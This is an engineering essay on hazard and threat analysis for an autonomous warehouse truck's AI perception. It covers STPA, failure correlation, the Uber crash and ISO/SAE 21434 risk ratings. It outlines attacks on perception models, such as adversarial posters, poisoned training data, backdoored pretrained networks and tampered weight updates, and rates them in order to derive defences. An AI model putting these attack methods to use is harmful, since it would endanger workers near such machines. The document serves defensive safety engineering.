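The truck can hit a worker even when no component fails. In one scenario, a worker walks behind the end of a rack. The camera model correctly drops the worker from its list, which covers only people in view. The list is now empty, so the planner correctly speeds up to 3 metres per second. The worker then steps out one metre ahead. The scanner and brakes react as specified, but at that speed the truck needs 3.6 metres to stop. The designers never decided which component should keep track of people who had gone out of sight. An FMEA could easily miss this gap because the camera model did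 not fail.

STPA suits learned models in that it doesn't require anyone to explain the network. The team asks what the planner would do with wrong, late or incomplete feedback, whatever the cause. The method also covers people. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists typical problems for human operators, including missing or delayed feedback and a mistaken idea of how the system behaves. A supervisor who thinks the trucks remember hidden workers has the second problem.

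The method gives no probabilities, and it can't reveal which images will fool the camera model. It is also harder to apply when the model is itself the controller. *RL-STPA* (2026) observes that the steps apply clearly to engineered components but must be reinterpreted for trained control policies. If one network turned camera images directly into brake commands, there would be no separate list of people to examine in step 4.

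STPA is also labour-intensive and dependent on experts, according to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025). It is hard to know when step 4 is finished. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps. Leveson cites evaluations in which STPA found more causal scenarios than older techniques. This supports the method, but she devised it, and a longer list of scenarios may still omit the one that causes the next accident.

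Analysts use STPA-Sec, the security extension of STPA, to look for ways someone could deliberately cause the same unsafe control actions. An attacker could raise the map's speed limit at the rack end or, elsewhere, record a genuine list from an empty aisle and resend it when the aisle is occupied. Every component would still be working, so a search for broken parts would not reveal either attack.

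STPA-Sec can miss attacks on a learned model's training data. Its control structure shows commands and feedback during operation, not training images, so the team may never consider an attack on those images unless it also diagrams the process that produces the weights. *Data Flow Based Extension of the System Theoretic Process Analysis* reports limitations of STPA-Sec for systems built around data flows and adapts the method to follow the data instead. The truck's team could likewise trace the data from image collection to update package.

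### Two faulty inputs

Suppose the planner receives a wrong position and an incomplete list of people at the same time. Let f1 be the probability that the wrong position makes the planner fail, and f2 the probability that the incomplete list does. An incomplete list may be harmless, for example when the person left off it is far from the truck's path.

If the two faults act independently, the planner escapes the first with probability 1 − f1 and the second with probability 1 − f2. It escapes both with probability (1 − f1)(1 − f2), so it fails with probability

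1 − (1 − f1)(1 − f2) = f1 + f2 − f1 f2

Bansal and colleagues use this formula to analyse when a safety monitor may rely on a model's output. With the illustrative values f1 = 0.1 and f2 = 0.5, the result is 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.55. Adding the two values would give 0.6, because the sum counts twice the cases in which both faults take effect.

The 0.55 applies only when both inputs are already faulty. To get the planner's overall failure rate, the team also needs to know how often each fault occurs. If the position is wrong 1% of the time and the list is incomplete 2% of the time, independently, the chances that each fault occurs and makes the planner fail are 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 and 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. The same formula then gives an overall failure rate of about 0.011, provided that the planner has no faults of its own.

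**Feedback loops.** Bansal and colleagues assume a graph without loops, evaluated at a single moment, and they exclude any connection that would send information backwards. The truck has a loop through the physical world. Hard braking tips the camera towards the floor, which may hide a person's upper body, and the planner may then release the brakes. *Estimating Maximum Error Impact in Dynamic Data-driven Applications for Resource-aware Adaption* (2016) shows one way to remove loops, which is to draw each repetition of a task as a new node. The truck's graph would then contain a separate planner node for each moment, so it would have no loops but would soon become very large.

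A component's errors are more likely to make another component fail if they persist from one moment to the next. Suppose the planner fails only if the camera model misses a person in ten images in a row, and the model misses the person in any one image with probability 0.1. If the misses were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be one in ten billion. But the misses are not independent if their cause, such as the person's dark coat, is present in every image. If each miss makes the next one 90% likely, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 4%.

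An attacker can choose the two faults so that they work together. If f1 and f2 keep their values and only their independence is lost, the damage is limited, because the result stays between 0.5 and 0.6. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) does this kind of calculation for a whole fault tree when the dependence is partly or entirely unknown. But an attacker can also create a combination that f1 and f2 don't describe. For example, a planner might always drive at walking pace in pedestrian aisles and slow down for listed people everywhere else. A wrong position alone is harmless because the planner still slows for the person on the list, and leaving a person off the list is harmless by itself in a pedestrian aisle because the truck is already slow. Both f1 and f2 are then zero, and so is the formula's result. Yet if an attacker causes both faults together, the truck drives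 at full speed towards someone who isn't on the list.

### How errors shrink, wait or grow

Several stages between the camera model and the wheels can change the size of an error. A tracker links detections from one image to the next. If it keeps each person for half a second after the last detection, a miss in a single image doesn't make it lose the person. It may also wait for three detections before it accepts a new person, so that a brief false detection doesn't stop the truck. At ten images a second, this delays acceptance of a real person by 0.2 seconds, during which a truck moving at 3 metres per second covers 60 centimetres.

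Planning can turn a small error in a person's estimated position into a large error in the truck's behaviour. If the planner slows only for people inside the truck's lane, a ten-centimetre error can determine whether it slows for someone at the edge of the lane, but has no effect for someone in the middle. Suppliers are likely to quote an average position error, which hides this difference.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) compares perception failures that occur in only one braking state with failures that can occur in all of them, and finds that the effect on the probability of an accident also depends on the controller's state. For the truck, losing track of a person just before braking should begin is likely to be worse than losing track of them once the truck has almost stopped.

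To study these effects, engineers don't have to simulate the network itself. A perception error model describes only the difference between the real scene and the model's output:

PEM(W) = W + ε

*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models perception in a car that follows another car, using W for the world as it is and ε for the error. The error combines random measurement noise with a switch that jumps between "detected" and "missed" at given average rates.

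Yan and colleagues simulated four controllers. At the lower miss rate, the car lost its measurement of the distance to the car ahead about once every two seconds, for a quarter of a second on average, or about 11% of the time. All four controllers coped with this when the car ahead drove steadily. In the hardest test, the car ahead kept changing speed, and misses began six times as readily. Each miss still lasted a quarter of a second on average, but misses now took up about 43% of the time. Three controllers became unstable, and the simulation showed collisions. Only the controller they had designed for these errors kept a stable distance.

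The comparison favours their design, because they built it for the same kind of errors used in the test. But it shows that the same perception errors can be harmless with one controller and dangerous with another, so whether a miss rate is acceptable depends on the controller. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed known error rates, although real rates change with weather and light, and that they left out constant bias. A companion paper, *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), adds a bounded bias and notes that small errors can build up, because each decision affects what the car perceives next.

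The truck's integrator needs only a record of the camera model's errors to use this method, even if the supplier keeps the weights secret. But ε describes only the errors someone has recorded. An attacker isn't limited to those, and will prefer to cause an error when the planner is most sensitive to it. A security analysis should therefore also search for the smallest error that makes the truck unsafe, however rare it is in normal use.

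### The Uber crash as a chain

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h, with an operator behind the wheel. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

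| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path that crosses the car's |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Car plans to steer around it |
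| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Car recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Car sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | Operator turns the steering wheel |

The system detected the pedestrian early, tracked her until the impact, and reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The first error was its unstable classification of her. This might have been harmless, since a car should avoid vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians alike, but the software discarded the object's tracking history whenever the classification changed. It repeatedly treated someone steadily crossing the road as a new object with no past movement, so it could not usefully predict where she was going. The design also did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

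The software then delayed its emergency response by one second. Uber had worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software waited to check the hazard or let the operator take over. After that second, the collision could no longer be prevented, and the software would not brake hard merely to soften it.

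The last safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down from about six seconds to about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

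A dependency graph of the car would need to include two dependencies that data-flow diagrams don't show. The software relied on the operator during the one-second delay but gave no alert when the delay began. The operator's attention also depended on the software, because people monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed recordings from the camera facing the driver's seat.

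Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brake module had no rule for conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Uber later changed its radar frequency so that both systems could run together. It also began keeping the tracking history when a classification changed, and phased out the one-second delay.

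Analysts using FMEA might have listed "wrong classification" as a minor failure, because the system still detected an object. With STPA, they would have started from the missing brake command and asked how the software could come to treat a moving person as stationary. The same question matters for security. An attacker could have kept erasing the pedestrian's history just by making her classification change repeatedly, even while every sensor still detected her.

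## Finding causes that make several components fail together

A second component helps only if it works while the first is failing, so engineers who rely on a backup have to search for causes that could disable both. The truck's fault tree includes a forged update because someone thought of that cause, but it leaves out the condensation that may form on both the camera lens and the scanner window when the truck leaves a cold store.

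ISO 26262 allows engineers to lower an integrity level through ASIL decomposition only if the elements involved are sufficiently independent. Engineers split one safety requirement into redundant requirements for two elements, so that at least one element needs a lower ASIL. For example, an ASIL D requirement may become two requirements at ASIL B, or one at D and one at QM. The second option suits anyone who wants to use a neural network, since the network can take the QM requirement. The reduction does not apply to requirements on random hardware failures.

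### Dependent failure analysis

Failures are dependent if the probability that they occur together is not the product of their separate probabilities. ISO 26262 distinguishes two kinds of dependent failure. In a common-cause failure, a single event or root cause directly makes two or more components fail, as the condensation would. In a cascading failure, one component's failure makes another fail. For instance, if the camera model crashes and floods the truck's network with error messages, the scanner's signal may no longer reach the brake controller.

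Freedom from interference means that no cascading failure between the components can violate a safety goal. *ISO 26262 independence and related terms*, a guide by the consultancy exida, explains that independence is stricter because it also rules out common-cause failures that could violate a safety goal. For example, separate networks might keep a camera crash from affecting the scanner, but a dip in battery voltage could still restart both.

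Two components may also fail in the same way, which ISO calls a common-mode failure. In one of its examples, a system compares two temperature sensors and switches to a safe state if they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors drift by similar amounts, the difference stays below 5 °C and the system keeps running. Similarly, comparing two detection models would raise no alarm if both missed the same person.

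*Dependent Failure Analysis For Safety-Critical IP And SoCs* (Chonnad, Iacob and Litovtchenko) describes how to search for such failures in chips, and the truck's team could follow the same steps. The team would first list the components that have to be independent. The AND gates in its fault tree are a good place to start because the tree's low probabilities come from assuming that the events below each gate rarely coincide. For each pair of components, the team would look for events that could start a dependent failure and for ways those events could affect both components. It would then choose a countermeasure, check that it works, and repeat the analysis if too much risk remains.

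Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* separates the root cause, which explains why a component failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several did. Looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities among the components. The table below draws on Rausand's list of similarities and on Eclipse S-CORE's *DFA failure initiators*, a checklist from an open-source project for vehicle software.

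| Kind of coupling | What to check | Example in the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Shared resources | Libraries, operating system, memory, processor time | The camera and positioning models run on one chip |
| Shared inputs | Sensor data, settings, constants | Both models use the same camera images |
| Communication | Messages that are late, repeated, corrupted or missing | The list of people and the scanner's signal use one network |
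| Unintended effects | One program blocks another or overwrites its memory | The event log uses up memory that the planner needs |
| Development | The same people, methods or tools | One engineer wrote both the planner and its tests |
| Environment and location | Moisture, heat, vibration, impact | A bump against a rack knocks the camera and scanner out of line |
| Maintenance | The same staff or procedures | A technician enters the wrong mounting height for both sensors |

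The S-CORE checklist even covers whether different developers share a social and cultural background. It has no entry for training data or pretrained models, but it tells users to add whatever is missing.

A shared factor can also affect both the likelihood of a failure and the severity of its consequences. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives an example in which vehicle tracking performance and the injury from a collision are statistically dependent, and this dependence increases the overall risk. In the warehouse, a crouching worker may be both harder for the camera model to recognise and more likely to suffer a head injury.

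### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model, the most common way to calculate the effect of shared causes, divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that affect every component in the group. Beta (β) is the share of failures that have a shared cause. The earlier formula for two faulty inputs gave the chance that at least one fault takes effect, but here both channels have to fail. If each fails with probability p per demand, then

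P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidences. Suppose, for illustration, that each channel fails once in 1,000 demands. If no failures have a shared cause, both channels fail together once in a million demands. If 5% do, the result is

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005

That is about 5 in 100,000, or roughly 50 times the figure for independent channels. Almost all of it comes from the first term, so adding a third channel with the same shared causes would hardly change the total. Making each channel ten times as reliable would reduce joint failures only tenfold, compared with a hundredfold if the channels were independent.

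The result depends heavily on β, which engineers often estimate from a checklist. According to Rausand, the roughly 40 questions in IEC 61508 give values between 0.5% and 5% for the logic that processes signals, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. Field data suggest that such values can be too low. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and recommended values from 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in an earlier industry handbook. Its value for gas detectors, 15%, would triple the joint figure above to about 15 in 100,000. The installations differed widely, and some had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups.

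These values describe conventional equipment and don't carry over to trained models. Two identical copies of the camera model will normally compute the same list from the same image, so β for recognition errors is close to 100%. Running the copies on separate computers protects the truck if one computer breaks down, but not if the model fails to recognise a dark coat.

The model is also crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every channel at once. Rausand mentions that gas detectors in a humid room may fail from the same cause but a long time apart. Detection models might likewise degrade at different times after a warehouse introduces new work jackets, giving staff a chance to notice the first failures before the backup gets worse too.

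### When an attacker looks for the shared cause

Even a well-measured β reflects how often shared causes have occurred by chance, and an attacker can search for one. An attack transfers if an input made to fool one model also fools another. Suppose that an input that fools the first channel also fools the second 30% of the time. If the first channel still fails once in 1,000 demands, both fail with probability

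0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003

or 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the independent figure.

This may still be far too optimistic, because it assumes that the first channel rarely meets an input that fools it. An attacker who can fool that channel at will would defeat both in 30% of attempts. If the attacker tries ten different inputs, each with an independent 30% chance of also fooling the second channel, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The risk then depends on how many attempts the attacker can make and whether anyone would notice the failed ones.

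### What two AI models can have in common

Suppose the truck's integrator buys a second detection model from another company, and the planner slows the truck if either model reports a person. The models have different suppliers and different weights, but they may still share several weaknesses:

- **Training data.** Both suppliers may have used the same public image collection. If it contains few kneeling people, both models may miss a kneeling worker, and anyone who corrupts the collection can affect both.
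- **A pretrained model.** Developers often start from a network that someone else trained on general images and adapt it to their task. Two suppliers who start from the same network may inherit the same blind spots, or the same hidden trigger if someone planted one.
- **Sensors.** If both models use the truck's only camera, a dirty lens can defeat both.
- **Accelerators and libraries.** Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, reports that University of Toronto researchers cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit in a graphics processor's memory. Two models on one processor would be exposed to the same hardware weakness, and a faulty library for resizing images could distort both their inputs.

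Assuming that two models fail independently greatly reduces the number of test cases needed, so the integrator may be tempted to assume it. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) explains for neural networks that the failure probabilities multiply under this assumption. A team needs about 3,000 representative test cases without a miss to show with 95% confidence that one model misses fewer than one person in 1,000. If two such models fail independently, both miss the same person fewer than one time in a million. Showing this directly, without assuming independence, takes about 3 million cases.

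The team can check the assumption with less work by collecting scenes in which the first model missed someone and running the second model on them. The share of these scenes in which the second model also misses the person is the conditional probability needed for the calculation, at least for the kinds of scene collected.

Comparing the two models' outputs without knowing who was really there will not reveal a person whom both models miss, because the outputs don't disagree. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) studies disagreements between camera and laser detectors object by object, which can show where one sensor compensates for the other.

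### Correlated errors in language models

Most recent measurements are of language models, which researchers can compare in large numbers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. An integrator who buys the two best models from different companies may therefore get less diversity than expected.

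Voting does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model gave the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but that answer often lost the vote. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters typically have correlations between 0.1 and 0.3.

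A correlation is not itself a probability of joint failure. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, connect the two with the formula

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. They had 15 models judge written claims and used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

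The error rates were high enough for many joint errors to be coincidences, so this is weaker evidence against diversity than it looks. In a safety system with rare failures, most joint failures come from correlation. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint failures from about 36 to 26 in 100,000 demands. That reduction is worthwhile, although the rate is still about 260 times what it would be if the channels failed independently. These correlations come from language models, and those between two person detectors might be quite different.

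Pairwise figures can also mislead when there are more than two models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covered 67 models and found that, on open-ended tasks, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as pairwise correlation implied. On multiple-choice questions, the models almost never all failed, even when the questions had the same content as an open-ended set. With only a few options, some model may well pick the right one by luck. A detector that has to find a person anywhere in an image is less likely to succeed by luck, so the open-ended results seem safer to rely on here.

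### Attacks on combined camera and laser perception

Sensors that work on different physical principles should share fewer weaknesses than two models that use the same camera. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) considers independence a reasonable assumption when, for example, sunlight blinds a camera but a radar keeps measuring distance. The assumption can fail if software freezes or delays data before the vehicle combines it. It can also fail when wear inside a sensor coincides with an outside disturbance, since the resulting errors may look like normal clutter.

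Experimental attacks have fooled different sensors together. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a 2021 attack by Cao and colleagues in which 3D-printed objects evaded every tested detector that combined camera and laser data. In 2022 Hallyburton and colleagues interfered only with the laser sensor and defeated all eight perception algorithms they tested, some of which also used a camera. In 2024 Li and colleagues used a single object to attack camera, laser and radar perception at once.

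According to *Agent-OBJ* (2026), many such attacks either require unrealistic access to the model's internals or disturb only one sensor's data. The objects in its experiments did not need that access. They transferred between different perception systems, including camera-only systems and those that combine sensors, and still worked from different viewpoints.

These results mostly concern detectors that merge sensor data before detecting objects, so false data from one sensor can corrupt the shared result. An object that causes such a detector to fail may still register as an obstacle in the stopping zone of the truck's separate scanner. The integrator would lose that protection by replacing the two channels with a single network that takes both inputs, even if the network scored better in ordinary tests.

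Robustness tests may leave out simultaneous attacks on several components. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests attacks on the camera or the radar but excludes attacks on both at once. This makes it easier to trace the effect of each sensor, but a good result would not show that the combined system can withstand an attack on both.

### One model at many sites

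A shared cause can also make sites fail together when they have no other contact. Suppose each of 100 warehouses loses its trucks on one day in 1,000. If the causes are independent, usually only one warehouse stops at a time, and the others can take over its urgent orders. If the only cause is a fault in a model they all use, all 100 stop on the same day. Each warehouse stops equally often on average in both cases, so data from a single warehouse can't show the difference.

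*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on large general-purpose AI models in critical infrastructure such as power, water and healthcare. It warns that when many operators rely on the same model, service, library or update channel, one compromise at the source could affect all of them. Operators may not know what they share, because tools for listing the components of an AI system are still immature.

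Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that empirical evidence for such chains of failure is sparse. Of the 226 sources they analysed, 157 addressed new capabilities for attack or defence, but only 23 addressed failures that spread between systems. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of observing and confirming such failures, and they caution that the counts do not measure how often incidents happen. In one of their examples, a constructed scenario, an electricity operator's AI assistant recommends an unsafe switching action after someone corrupts its sources. The mechanism is plausible, but no one can yet reliably estimate how often it occurs.

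Conventional software has failed this way. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration update for Falcon, its protection software for Windows computers. Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, so its failure crashed the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many of them were at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers kept crashing as they started up, and staff had to repair them by hand.

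The root cause of the CrowdStrike outage was that the update required 21 input values and the Falcon program supplied only 20. The coupling factor, which made many computers fail together, was the delivery method. CrowdStrike sent this kind of update to its customers without a staged rollout, including those who had chosen to delay new versions of Falcon. A company with a backup server in another city could lose both servers if both ran Falcon.

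The failure began in a security component, without any attack. The truck's engineers could create the same coupling by installing the same intrusion-detection program on both the planner's computer and the brake controller. Before they do, they need to know whether the truck can still stop if that program crashes on both.

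## Turning hazards into security requirements

Once engineers know which failures endanger people, they still have to decide how well the truck must resist someone trying to cause those failures. Road-vehicle engineers do this with threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which rates possible attacks by impact and feasibility.

The procedure comes from ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*. The standard covers series-production road vehicles and prescribes no particular technology, so the warehouse truck example uses its method but is outside its scope. In the European Union, the truck would fall under the Machinery Regulation, which has a clause on "protection against corruption", meaning interference with hardware, software or data. The draft standard for that clause, CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), does not cover the safety of control systems. In January,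 CEMA said in its *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) that it expected no harmonised standards before late 2026.

### From assets to attack paths

The analysis starts with assets, which are things worth protecting, such as the camera model's weights. The standard's own example is a car headlamp, which Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, work through as follows:

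- **Asset:** the message that switches the lamp on or off. The property to protect is its integrity.
- **Damage scenario**, an adverse consequence for road users: the lamp goes out at night and the car hits a tree.
- **Threat scenario**, a potential cause of the damage: someone forges the "off" message.
- **Attack path**, the deliberate actions that carry out the threat: an attacker takes over the navigation unit through Bluetooth and sends false signals, which the gateway forwards to the lamp's switch.

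The truck's team can take most of its damage scenarios from the hazard analysis, but it also needs people who know how attackers work. In *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026), experts evaluated a joint analysis method. Most had a safety background, and the paper acknowledges that they may therefore have missed key security aspects.

Engineers rate the impact of each damage scenario as negligible, moderate, major or severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. Some methods merge the categories. Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025), in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, describe a weighted sum:

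impact = 10 × (safety + financial) + operational + privacy

Each category gets a score of 0, 1, 10 or 100. Safety and financial harm have the same weight, so a severe financial loss scores as much as a life-threatening injury. The headlamp example keeps the categories separate, which suits the truck better.

### From feasibility to a risk value

The standard gives three example methods for rating feasibility. The most detailed one assigns points for the effort an attack requires. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists the point values.

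| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the component | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

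A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the easiest path normally sets the rating. Engineers then look up the risk value, from 1 to 5, in a matrix such as the standard's example below.

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
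| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The forged headlamp message has severe impact and medium feasibility, so its risk value is 4.

Finally, the team decides how to treat the risk. It can avoid the risk by removing its source, reduce it, share it with another party, or retain it. To reduce a risk, the team sets a security goal and derives requirements from it. If the team shares a risk, or retains it because of an assumption, the team records the reason as a claim that someone can check later.

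*Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2025) explains two additions to this scheme. A cybersecurity assurance level sets how rigorously engineers must work, much as an integrity level does for safety. Each requirement takes the level of its goal, and engineers develop each component to the highest level among its requirements. A targeted attack feasibility is the feasibility rating an attack should have once the protection is in place. A customer can use it to tell a supplier how strong that protection must be. Both terms are defined in ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles* (2026), which was still a draft in July.

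### A tampered model update

The scanner's stopping zone is only 2 metres, so it can't stop a truck travelling at 3 metres per second in time, and people depend on the camera model to slow the truck down. Suppose someone replaces the model's weights with a version that overlooks people in orange jackets. The damage scenario is a collision with a worker, and its safety impact is severe.

An attacker could do this in two ways. The first is to buy a used controller of the same type and read the secret update key through a debug port that the manufacturer left open. If every truck uses the same key, the attacker can sign altered weights and send them over the warehouse's wireless network. The second is to steal a release engineer's login and put altered weights into the official release. The table gives invented ratings for both paths and for a printed pattern that hides people from the camera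 model.

| Factor | Shared key | Stolen login | Printed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17 (medium) | 21 (low) | 11 (high) |

The shared key is the easier path to a tampered update, so the feasibility is medium and the risk value is 4. Another of the standard's methods bases feasibility only on whether the attacker works over a network, nearby, locally or with physical access. Reading the key takes physical access to a controller, which that method always rates very low, so the risk value drops to 2. Breier and Hou show that two of the three example methods have this flaw. Under both, a fleet-wide key behind an open debug port gets the same rating as a key inside a tested secure chip.

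The manufacturer can remove the shared-key path by switching to public-key signatures. Each truck then holds only a public key, which can check a signature but not create one. The stolen-login path remains, with low feasibility and a risk value of 3. If a second person must approve every release, the window of opportunity might change from moderate to difficult. That would raise the total to 27, lower the feasibility to very low and reduce the risk value to 2.

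It makes sense to start with the easiest attack path. While the debug port is open, a laboratory test of whether the key leaks through the chip's power consumption is a waste of money, because an attacker can get the same key through the port with less effort. In seven of the ten published attacks that Breier and Hou reviewed, the attackers used a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism. Only four studies included an attack on a cryptographic computation.

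The resulting requirement could read:

*The truck shall install new weights or settings only if their signature matches the supplier's public key and their version number is higher than the installed one. Otherwise it shall keep the installed version and log the attempt.*

The requirement covers settings because the update service also delivers the size of the scanner's stopping zone. A tester can send the truck a package with one altered bit, an unsigned package, a package signed with the wrong key, and a genuine but outdated release. The truck passes if it rejects all four.

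The software that installs updates has to meet this requirement, since a model can't verify its own weights. But the signature check won't stop an attacker with a stolen login, whose altered weights would have a genuine signature. To guard against that attacker, the supplier's release process needs its own requirements, such as the second approval and a test on images that the developers cannot change. The test would still miss the altered weights if none of its images showed an orange jacket.

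### A misleading object in view

Someone could also hang a poster in an aisle, printed with a pattern that makes the camera model overlook people standing near it. Under the ratings above, this attack has high feasibility, severe impact and a risk value of 5. The tampered update scored only 4 even though it could affect every truck in the fleet, because the risk value doesn't count how many trucks an attack reaches. Breier and Hou record separately whether an attack extends beyond one unit.

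In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) rated similar attacks on the cameras of automated cars. They rated attacks using a crafted object or a sticker on a vehicle as medium feasibility and high risk. They also rated poisoned training data as high risk, because they considered it easy to insert manipulated images into a dataset. They describe the ratings as their own subjective judgement.

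The rating for delayed outputs looks too low. Pavlitska and colleagues accept the risk and recommend monitoring because they consider latency an internal issue. But their list of threats includes an attacker who delays the messages to the planner, and they warn in their hazard analysis that late perception can prevent the car from braking in time.

A requirement to protect against the poster could apply to the supplier, the warehouse or the scanner. The supplier can train the model on such patterns. This makes the attack harder but may not eliminate the weakness, which Pavlitska and colleagues think may be inherent in neural networks. The warehouse can ban posters in the aisles and check for them every shift, but a pattern could also arrive on a pallet label or a jacket. Printed patterns don't affect the scanner, so with a 4-metre stopping zone it could stop the truck regardless of the camera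 model's output.

The main requirement should therefore be that the scanner and brake controller stop the truck before it reaches a person standing in the aisle, even when the camera model's list is empty. A tester can check this by disconnecting the model. The longer zone will make the truck stop more often near racks, because the scanner can't tell people from pallets. The model still needs its own requirement, to keep those stops rare and to protect people who step out from the side.

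### Making robustness testable

"The model shall be robust to adversarial inputs" is not a requirement anyone can test. Some input will always defeat the model, if only a black cloth over the lens, so a strict tester would fail every model and a lenient one could pass any. The sentence becomes testable once it specifies a set of disturbances D, a metric m and a threshold θ:

for every disturbance δ in D, m(δ) ≥ θ

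For the truck, these could be:

- **Disturbances:** any flat printed pattern up to A3 size, fixed to a wall or the floor within 2 metres of the person, in normal warehouse lighting.
- **Metric:** the share of approaches in which the model lists the person in three consecutive images before the truck is 4 metres away.
- **Threshold:** 99%.

The distance comes from the truck's stopping distance of 3.6 metres, and the three images from the tracker's rule for accepting a new person.

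Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, derives requirements of this kind for a stop-sign detector. Hawkins starts with the number of stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, then factors in the car's braking performance and the number of images it takes of each sign. The detector must therefore detect a sign in 95% of images within 80 metres. It must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

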